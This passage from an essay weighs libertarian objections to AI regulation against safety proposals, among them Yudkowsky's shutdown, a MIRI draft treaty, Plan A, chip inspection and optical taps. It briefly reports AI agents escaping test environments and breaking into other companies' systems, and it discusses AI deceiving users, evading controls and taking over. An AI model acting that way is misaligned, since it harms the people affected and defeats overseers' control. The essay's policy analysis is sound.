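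Andreessen concedes that motives don't settle the question, so he also addresses extinction directly. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no goals because it is not alive. But a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive, and the two sides dispute whether people would keep control of a much more capable system. He makes a stronger point when he asks what would falsify the fear. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, though researchers can test whether models deceive their users or evade controls, and the results could strengthen or weaken the case for it.

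Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, central planning and the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's name for the single state in which history would end. Andreessen shares Thiel's fear of such a state but does not explain how rules on AI would produce it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of harm done by technologies.

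The claim about deaths can be put into numbers. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths and that a pause delays it by one year. The pause then costs 30 million lives, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

30 million / 8 billion = 0.375%.

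Leaving aside any risk of tyranny, anyone who counts lives this way should therefore support a one-year pause that removes even half a percentage point of extinction risk. Andreessen would still oppose the pause because he thinks there is almost no extinction risk to remove, and the charge of murder has no bearing on whether he is right about that.

### The White House meetings

In late 2024 Andreessen made the capture argument more specific. He said Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that year not to fund AI startups, because the government intended to work closely with two or three large companies and shut out the rest. If officials did say this, it would be excellent evidence for the capture argument, since they would have admitted the plan to the people it was meant to exclude.

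Andreessen almost certainly met senior officials, but it is much less certain what they said. Masnick (2026), in the technology blog Techdirt, quotes a July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz named the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been among the favoured few, had also met officials alongside other companies, and he disputed the account, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Even Power Line, a sympathetic conservative blog, found it "not at all clear" whether anyone had laid out such a plan, in *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024).

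Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, described a more modest aim in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said the administration was building a foundation for a technology that would arrive after it had left office. This does not rule out a careless remark in a private meeting. But in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, which fits poorly with a plan to leave AI to two or three companies.

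Andreessen went on to support Donald Trump, whose administration used its power over AI more forcefully than Biden's had. In June 2026 it put export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick (2026) accuses the investors who had warned about Biden of cheering when Trump did what they had feared. The White House has also influenced model releases without any specific legal authority to block them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who calls the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Defeating a licensing law evidently does not keep the government out of AI, and companies may instead face officials who can make demands without a published threshold or a right of appeal. Libertarians should object to that even more than to a licensing law.

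Andreessen's view of politics also weakens his complaint. He told Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, that every society has been an oligarchy. When she asked whether he was a turncoat or had moved from a corrupt elite to a new one, he answered "Both". On that view, the capture argument is mainly a dispute about which elite should control AI, and people who distrust all concentrated power have little reason to take his side.

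### Companies that ask for regulation

David Sacks directed the same suspicion at AI companies in September 2026, after the heads of several had called for a slowdown. He asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), a report for the conservative site Townhall. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, similarly criticized people who had signed a letter on pacing AI, according to a summary by The AI Daily Brief. Ball, who had signed the letter, called it prudent contingency planning.

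Game theory offers a good explanation for why a company that sincerely feared AI might refuse to stop alone and still ask for regulation. Suppose that two companies would each score 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one slowed, it would score 0 and its rival would score 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer a rule that made them both slow down. A company that wanted a cartel would also refuse to stop alone and ask for regulation, so an observer can infer very little about a company's motives from the request.

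The kind of rule a company asks for would be better evidence of whether it wants a cartel. A rule that burdens the leading developers most and exempts smaller rivals is hard to explain as an attempt to form one. Sacks has more reason for suspicion when companies seek relief from antitrust law, because an agreement to train fewer models could easily become an agreement about prices. But antitrust lawyers deal with this kind of worry routinely, and a narrow exemption with an outside monitor would address much of it.

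### "1984" and "The Terminator"

Andreessen's larger claim concerns speech. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", through which people learn, work and deal with the state. Whoever decides what AI may say would then have more power than any censor has had. He also makes the ratchet argument that restrictions on AI speech will keep expanding, writing that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". His evidence is social media, where companies began by removing hate speech and obvious falsehoods. In his account, government agencies and activists then demanded the removal of more and more speech that they disliked.

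The history of social media partly supports this, but it also includes large reversals. Elon Musk cut back moderation after he bought Twitter in 2022, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. American law on political speech has also become less restrictive over a longer period, including in 1969, when the Supreme Court narrowed the grounds on which a state may punish people for advocating violence. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong. Andreessen could reply that a sale and an election reversed the companies' policies, and that a law written for AI would be harder to undo.

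Jacobs points out that the people who fear extinction are mostly not the people who want speech codes, and gives Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon need not mention political opinions. An agency that reviewed models before release could still take an interest in the political views they express, so a libertarian might reasonably ask for a law forbidding this.

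Sacks made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview with Andreessen's firm, a16z (*David Sacks*, 2025). He said the main risk from AI was "1984", not "The Terminator", meaning that he worried more about rulers using AI to watch people and distort what they read than about AI rebelling. He also accused some AI companies of using fear to capture their regulators.

But the surveillance state that Sacks warns about is a danger of AI itself, and laws that forbid a government to use AI for mass surveillance are a form of AI governance. The danger is also more than speculative. Platformer reports that three large labour unions sued the State and Homeland Security departments in October 2025, alleging that they used AI to monitor people according to their views. Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of exploiting fear, later refused to drop its limits on surveillance in a dispute with the Pentagon,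 although the administration he had served was pressing it to do so.

Sacks's preferred policy also weakens a protection libertarians value. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), he and his colleagues pushed for federal law to override state AI laws. A single national rule would spare companies the cost of complying with fifty different ones, but it would also remove the option of leaving one state's AI rules for another's.

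### Howard's argument about unequal power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, makes a more careful case that doesn't assume AI is harmless. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. Howard thinks such rules would cause some regulatory capture that people could live with if AI stops well short of superintelligence, but could destroy society if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

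The reasoning for the second case runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. Regulators who demand a guarantee must therefore keep the full model away from the public, who get a restricted service instead.
3. People with the full model can retrain it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage keeps growing.
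4. Everyone who wants power will try to join them, by stealing the model, spending perhaps $100 million to train another or taking over the licensing board.
5. Limits on computing power won't stop this, because people can pool ordinary gaming hardware over the internet. Enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers.

The first four steps make the capture argument, but with a much worse outcome than high prices. Howard thinks such large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjection. He supports the last step, the necessity argument, with a paper by Yonadav Shavit, who designed ways to monitor AI chips. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable. But Shavit was describing what enforcement should not attempt, whereas Howard treats exhaustive enforcement as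 the only kind that could work.

Howard's alternative is to give everyone the full power of AI. He argues that most people are not bad, and that they would use it to protect one another, much as many eyes find the flaws in open-source software. The proportion of good people matters less than he suggests, though. Suppose that a billion people have a powerful model and that only one in 100 million wants to cause a catastrophe. That leaves ten attackers. If defenders stop each attempt with a probability of 99%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

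1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10%. If they stop each with a probability of 90%, it is about 65%. Openness is safe only if defence is extremely reliable, and Howard does not show that it would be. His opponents have a matching gap, since they seldom estimate the chance that a small group with exclusive access would abuse it.

Two of Howard's supporting claims look weaker now. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. AI agents have since escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, so developers can cause harm before they release anything. He also wrote that there was plenty of time, and cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 1%. Max Hodak, who shares Howard's fear of surveillance, said in November 2026 that current models already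 count as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

Howard supports some regulation. He would regulate high-risk uses such as medicine, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require audits before some kinds of connection. He would also secure equipment that an attacker needs, such as machines that print DNA. A libertarian who quotes his warning about centralised power is therefore quoting someone who accepts several of the measures on the lower part of the ladder.

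In his blog post *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, Brian Chau attacks the same white paper more bluntly, accusing its authors of wanting total authoritarianism. Yet he calls their plan competent and grants that it "at least doesn't include normal users", because it targets AI and hardware companies. He still fears that the state would later use those companies to censor individuals. Despite the title, he makes the capture and ratchet arguments, and the paper is not evidence that AI safety requires totalitarianism.

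Hodak's version of the necessity argument, that a training ban needs a surveillance state, is plausible if the ban covers all training, since a hobbyist could break it at home. But the pause that Hendrycks had put to the panel would stop only the biggest training runs. Howard's point about pooled hardware could extend the argument to that pause, but only if scattered machines can match a large data centre, which is an engineering question. Hendrycks told the panel that he had once favoured narrow technical rules and turned to "a more blunt intervention" after companies blocked them for years. If he is typical, companies make a pause more likely when they block modest rules.

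Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has made a commercial version of Howard's case. In a July 2024 letter defending open-weight models, he argued that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that closed models offered little protection from hostile states because those states are good at stealing models that fit on a thumb drive. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released. He did not call for new laws, but he accepted that some models might be too dangerous to give to everyone.

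### Defence and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and with Howard that concentrated power is dangerous. He also takes the risk of extinction seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Inventors and investors would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters against pandemics, provably secure software and tools that let the public check disputed claims without a central censor. If defence became easy enough, nobody would need a world government to prevent a catastrophe. In Bostrom's terms, Buterin wants to make the world less vulnerable while keeping it divided among many independent powers.

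In a second essay in January 2025, Buterin acknowledged that AI may become dangerous before the defences are ready. He would begin with stronger legal liability. If that proved inadequate, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One mechanism he suggested would require industrial AI chips to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not switch off only an enemy's machines.

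This design matters to the necessity argument because it would stop large-scale AI without anyone reading what people type or compute. It would still give three institutions a collective off switch, and any one of them could threaten to withhold its signature. But abuse would hurt the abuser's own country as much as any other, so the switch would be a poor tool for tyranny. The design was also proposed by a committed opponent of centralised power, which shows that people can fear world government without rejecting every pause.

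Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose such controls on different grounds. They distinguish non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, from resilience, which limits the damage when someone misuses it. They argue that non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone. In an earlier critique of licensing, which Howard cites, they warned that a handful of developers would have too much influence over people's attitudes and the boundaries of acceptable speech. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences at the point of attack, such as email providers blocking fraudulent messages whether or not AI wrote them.

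Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to build resilience to AI because people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology," describes a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the medical software company Epic, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious, but they don't deter a criminal, who can try an unreliable tool a thousand times and needs it to work only once. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect gradual change in medicine than in cyberattacks.

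### How many people share the fear

In 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra published a survey of more than 600 technology founders and chief executives, comparing their politics with those of campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs mostly supported higher taxes on the rich and programmes for the poor, as Democratic donors did, but were much closer to Republican donors in their dislike of regulation. Only about a quarter wanted a state limited to defence and policing, roughly Nozick's minimal state.

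The researchers also surveyed university students and found similar attitudes among those studying computer science. This suggests that the dislike of regulation does not come only from owning a company that regulators might restrict, which counts against the simplest charge of self-interest. The survey also shows that most founders who distrust regulators are not libertarians, so Thiel and Andreessen are unrepresentative of their industry. But the survey is older than the dispute about AI, and a founder who opposes labour rules might still want a treaty on superintelligence.

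The public leans strongly the other way. In surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% feared too little regulation and about a fifth feared too much. Among the experts, 56% feared too little, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the public's view. However, the question was about national regulation, and someone could want stricter American rules and still fear a global authority.

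Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026), in Fortune, reports that talk of extinction has since become mainstream. The opponents of regulation are few, but they make up for it with money. The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) describes a political fund, backed by co-founders of Palantir and OpenAI, that spent millions to keep Bores, a New York legislator, out of Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law doesn't monitor anyone's computer or stop any training run, so fear of a surveillance state cannot explain why the fund's backers spent so much against him.

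## What safety advocates' plans would monitor and forbid

The RAISE Act requires documents from large developers. Other proposals go much further, and a few would stop the training of stronger models worldwide. The terms of each plan show whom it would monitor, what it would forbid, who would enforce it and how that power would end.

### Yudkowsky's article and the quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train AI, and to end all large training runs. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. The ban would be worldwide and indefinite, with no exception for governments or armies. He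 thought he might exempt systems trained only on problems in biology.

Yudkowsky also wanted governments to track all GPUs sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should fear the violation more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states would enforce an agreement, though some critics have misread this as a call for private violence. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. That goes well beyond ordinary arms control, which exists largely to make nuclear war less likely.

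Critics argued in 2023 that a lasting pause would need global surveillance, and supporters replied that nobody was proposing any. The supporters had a reasonable case, because most of them wanted to limit only models above some size. Even Brian Chau granted that the white paper he attacked exempted normal users. But Yudkowsky's demand to track all GPUs was global, and taken literally it covers the graphics cards in gaming computers. Much of the quarrel arose because people used "surveillance" to mean both a register of where chips are, which was the only kind Yudkowsky had asked for, and the recording of what people say and do, which libertarians chiefly fear.

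### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky's article left most of the details open. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supply them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would forbid all members from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect the ban to last decades if necessary.

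Members would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

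The limits on hardware are stricter than those on training. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips would monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by one estimate the largest in 2025, would take them a thousand years. At least one reader thought the limit a bit too low for this reason. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms will achieve more with the same hardware.

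Libertarians have more to fear from the treaty's limits on research. Member countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding any work on an international office's banned list. The list could include research on better training methods and more efficient chips, though research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, and the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

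The proposed treaty's advocates dislike its research ban but think it necessary. If algorithms kept improving, training a dangerous AI would eventually take so little hardware that inspectors would have to watch consumer computers, which the advocates consider morally undesirable. In effect, the treaty would restrict scientific speech to avoid mass surveillance. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

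An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would approve surprise inspections and appoint the director of a technical body, and either country could veto a decision. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations and adopt its own amendments. The director could change the limits on training, chips or research immediately if delay seemed dangerous, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

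This arrangement falls short of a full world government because it deals only with AI and two rivals would have to agree on everything important. But a country outside the council would have good reason to see it as a world government for AI. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. As a last resort, any member could use sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop a prohibited project, whether or not the country responsible had joined. The strikes would have to be proportionate, could not aim to take territory or change a regime, and would have to stop when the threat ended. The precedents in the commentary include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

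A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The treaty has no expiry date. Leaders might lift the restrictions once governments could control misuse and researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. Either council member could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely, since both would have to agree to lift them.

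Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest joint control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their main defence is that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little could stop them from keeping that power permanently. This argument should carry weight with anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade Thiel, who expects far less from AI.

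### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents the group's recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which the American government makes only good decisions and delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The plan would slow AI much less than the draft treaty would, and would let companies keep training better models under supervision.

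*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a deal between the United States and China. The two countries do not trust each other, so they make cheating very difficult. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The planners think governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the plan, the whole world stops new training while the two governments negotiate. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using it to solve alignment.

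Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Software on the chips would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time. This would be more dangerous than the switch Vitalik Buterin proposed, which could only stop every chip at once, but either government would expect the other to retaliate if it used this power. After 2030 the two countries would also stop large companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search people's computers for old ones. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that others with enough hardware could build something comparable.

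Plan A's approach to research is nearly the opposite of the draft treaty's. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes the plan's basic rule that governments let each other see all AI research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader objected that this would help someone discover an algorithm able to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another commenter, apparently one of the plan's authors, replied that such rules would damage public debate about the risks, but was open to them if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

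Some of the plan's powers go well beyond controlling chips. If AI produced explosive economic growth, the governments would confine that growth to special zones that all parties monitored heavily. Other countries that followed the rules would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The plan assumes that the deal would be fragile. Alexander notes that arms treaties often collapse, that hidden chips would become more dangerous with time and that training would keep getting cheaper, so he thinks governments should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two. His worry that the deal might not last is almost the reverse of the fear that an emergency authority would last forever. But the plan would hardly end in a return to ordinary government. Around 2040, once people are very sure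 that AI systems are aligned, governments would give those systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans would continue to make policy. An aligned AI could protect people from a dictator by refusing an order to launch missiles during a coup, but if people were wrong about its alignment, they could not vote it out.

### Pauses, delays and bills

Dan Hendrycks proposes an indefinite pause, like Yudkowsky's, but only on the biggest training runs. Constantin reports that he told the conference panel companies could meanwhile make their models more reliable, fix security flaws and help to repair critical infrastructure. A pause in the United States alone would require inspectors only at the largest American data centres. A global pause would need an international inspectorate, but it could ignore clusters hundreds of times larger than the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold.

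Dario Amodei would slow companies down without stopping them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for compulsory tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September he proposed a three-part slowdown, the last part of which involves coordination between governments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then set out principles for legislation, one of which would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

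To enforce the longer wait, an inspector would have to know what a company's own AI systems were working on. That would intrude on the company, but the inspector would have no reason to look at anyone else's computer.

The three bills before Congress are also national measures. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the bills would preserve some of the competition between states that libertarians value. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators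 inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

| Proposal | Who is watched | What is forbidden | Who enforces it | Effect on research or speech | How the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's shutdown | Buyers of GPUs, large clusters | Large training runs everywhere | Allied governments, by force if necessary | No ban on publication | Indefinite |
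| Draft treaty | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, chipmakers, AI researchers | Training above 10²⁴ operations, banned research | US–China council and members, by force as a last resort | Bans on publishing, teaching and funding some research | No expiry; the council must agree to lift it |
| Plan A | Chip factories, their customers, data centres | Training above a rising ceiling, new open-weight models after 2030 | United States and China, each able to halt chips | Compulsory openness, with bans by agreement | Aligned AI takes over some powers around 2040 |
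| Hendrycks's pause | Developers of the largest models | The biggest training runs | Governments | Safety and security work continues | Indefinite |
| Anthropic's pacing plan | Frontier developers | Early use of a new model to build the next | Companies first, then regulators | Delays AI-assisted research | Each wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Models judged dangerous | Commerce Department | Could stop publication of a model's weights | Repeal by Congress |
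| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Release of advanced models without approval | Commerce Department | Could stop publication of a model's weights | Repeal by Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers, from inside | Dangerous models, growth in capabilities above a limit | Commerce Department | Could slow research on capabilities | Repeal by Congress |

### Xanax factories

Several critics called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander replied in July 2026, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by comparing its chip rules with American controls on prescription drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the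 system extremely annoying, and it sometimes causes crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people hardly notice the rules. He expects chip factories to be even easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

Alexander roughly guesses that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in regulatory burden. His own figures were 40th and 75th, and a chip expert he consulted said 20th and 95th. He also expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

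He accepts that if factories made so many phones and laptops that someone could secretly train a frontier model on them, governments might have to tax the devices until manufacturers redesigned their chips. He also calls the end of new open-weight models a real loss of freedom, although he thinks economic pressure or security fears may end them anyway. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt this ban but drop the duty to publish research, which the planners included to spread power.

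Alexander's comparison with drug control is a good answer to people who think that inspecting factories leads to tyranny. Plan A's chip rules are even less intrusive in one respect, because they include no database of individual customers like the one for patients. But drug control also has a much harsher side. Alexander himself mentions that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. He can reply that AI chips resemble legal drugs, because they have a few known makers and mostly law-abiding buyers. This reply holds as long as dangerous training needs specialised chips.

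A larger difference is that inspecting AI systems could reveal what people have told them about their health, businesses and politics, whereas inspecting a Xanax factory reveals nothing about what patients are thinking.

### The optical taps

One detailed critique of Plan A focused on this difference. To verify the deal, governments would tap the optical cables in data centres, which would give them physical access to AI traffic as readable text. The planners expect most of the economy to run on AI, so governments would have access to nearly everything. If someone asked an AI for business advice or an election campaign strategy, the government would be able to read the conversation.

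Plan A includes a privacy rule, zero data retention, under which companies store neither users' questions nor the answers, but it covers only a small part of the world's computing. The plan would allow full protection on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, partial protection on up to 100 million and none on up to 100 billion. If the world reached all these limits, full protection would cover about one-millionth of the total, and partial protection about 0.1%. The critic also found nothing to make the two governments keep their promise. Each could halt the other's chips for breaking the limits on training, but neither would have much reason to do so over the privacy of ordinary users, so a government could abandon the privacy rule and keep the taps.

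The same critic complained that the planners had not explained how the United States and China would settle disagreements about which research to forbid, apart from bargaining and threatening to shut down each other's chips. This omission matters for liberty as well as stability, because people can hardly hold an authority to its limits if nobody has written down how it decides.

One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives. Without a deal, fewer companies in fewer countries would have the best AI, and the public would know much less about how they trained it, so companies and governments could abuse their power more easily. The author admitted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and change to a more authoritarian version, but thought the same was true of every other plan. The author also said that Plan A would still work reasonably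 well without the ban on open-weight models and with the privacy rule covering a much larger share of AI use.

Another participant doubted that the plan was worse for privacy than the present course, since the American government can in theory already read conversations with models on large companies' servers. A third replied that officials currently have to demand stored records from a company and give a reason, even if it is a lie, but would not need to ask the company if they had direct access to the hardware.

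The author's answer is fairly persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race, but a libertarian could prefer a version of the plan that better protects privacy. The willingness to give up the open-weight ban suggests that this is possible. The taps may also be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors permitted only slow connections, prohibited training would be impractical and nobody would need to read users' text, though later advances in training might defeat this method.

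Another participant, who would prefer a longer and stricter halt, argued that for any plan that limits AI while spreading power widely, there is a similar plan that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that governments would rationally choose the second. This resembles the ratchet argument, except that the abuse is present from the start. The author replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single dictator. Libertarians who value rival states should find some merit in that reply, but it depends on the smaller countries having real influence, and the plan gives them very little.

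### Toner's warning about central control

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that many of the safety movement's favourite solutions lean towards central control. She used the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, in which people try many things and learn from one another's mistakes, and stasis, in which an authority tries to fix the outcome in advance. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and she recognised that AI could itself destroy a dynamic society if it took control or gave too much power to a few people.

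The distinction between stasis and dynamism is more useful than asking whether a plan is strict. The draft treaty's list of approved training methods is a clear case of stasis, because developers of larger models could use a new idea only after officials had accepted it. Plan A has elements of both, since its ceiling on capabilities is a central decision but its compulsory sharing of research would let many companies compete below that ceiling. An audit law fits with dynamism if competing auditors can develop better tests. The MONITOR Act could lead to either stasis or dynamism, depending on whether the regulator approved models for meeting a published standard or for using methods it already knew.

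Toner's criticism also explains why safety advocates and libertarians often fail to address each other's arguments. Advocates describe the limits they would place on an authority, while libertarians ask who could correct it if it made a bad decision. The draft treaty has many safeguards against the misuse of force, but its two-member council could amend them without a vote of the treaty's other members. The treaty therefore doesn't meet Hayek's condition that an international authority be unable to use its powers for any purpose other than the intended one.

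### Which plans fit the critics' description

These plans would mostly monitor chips, data centres and a limited number of companies and researchers. None would monitor "every keystroke everywhere", as Thiel said that controlling AI would require. Hodak's "exhaustive surveillance state" therefore describes them poorly, although their limits might fail if training AI came to require only ordinary computers.

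The fear of a global authority has much more support in the texts. The draft treaty comes closest to what Thiel and Hodak describe. It would bind every country, restrict research and publication, make withdrawal very difficult and continue until two governments agreed to end it. Yudkowsky's shutdown would also be global and backed by force, but it would not restrict publication. Plan A would leave more room for competition and open research, but its inspection system could enable governments to read an enormous amount of private conversation. Its authors intend to prevent dictatorship, but a government that wanted one could still find the inspection equipment useful.

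The description does not fit the three bills, because Congress could repeal any of them and companies could still move abroad. However, the MONITOR Act substantially supports the capture argument, and the SAFE AI Act would give a regulator unusually broad power over research. The description also does not fit the domestic parts of Amodei's plan, though the plan's last stage could raise the same problems as the treaty if governments agreed to enforce a common pace. Hendrycks's pause would fit only if countries made it global and gave its inspectors powers well beyond the largest data centres.

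## How far the monitoring of computing power would have to spread

Thiel predicted that someone would have to monitor every keystroke. None of these plans proposes that, but they might still lead to it, depending on how little computing power is needed to train a dangerous AI. As long as training takes a building full of specialised chips, inspectors can ignore nearly everyone. If a few machines in a garage were enough, inspectors would have to monitor places like that too, or accept that the ban had failed.

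In *AI doomers will doom us*, an online video script, Haldar describes how the monitoring might spread. Governments would start by looking inside data centres and requiring chips that report forbidden training. Ordinary processors can also train AI, so governments would then police all computing and abolish encryption. Next they would watch every chip factory, search for secret ones and look for unusual electricity use. But governments would need each further step only if people could do dangerous training on hardware that the previous step did not cover. At present, the ordinary processor in a home computer is tens to thousands of times slower at training AI than an AI chip.

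### Why inspectors can see large training runs

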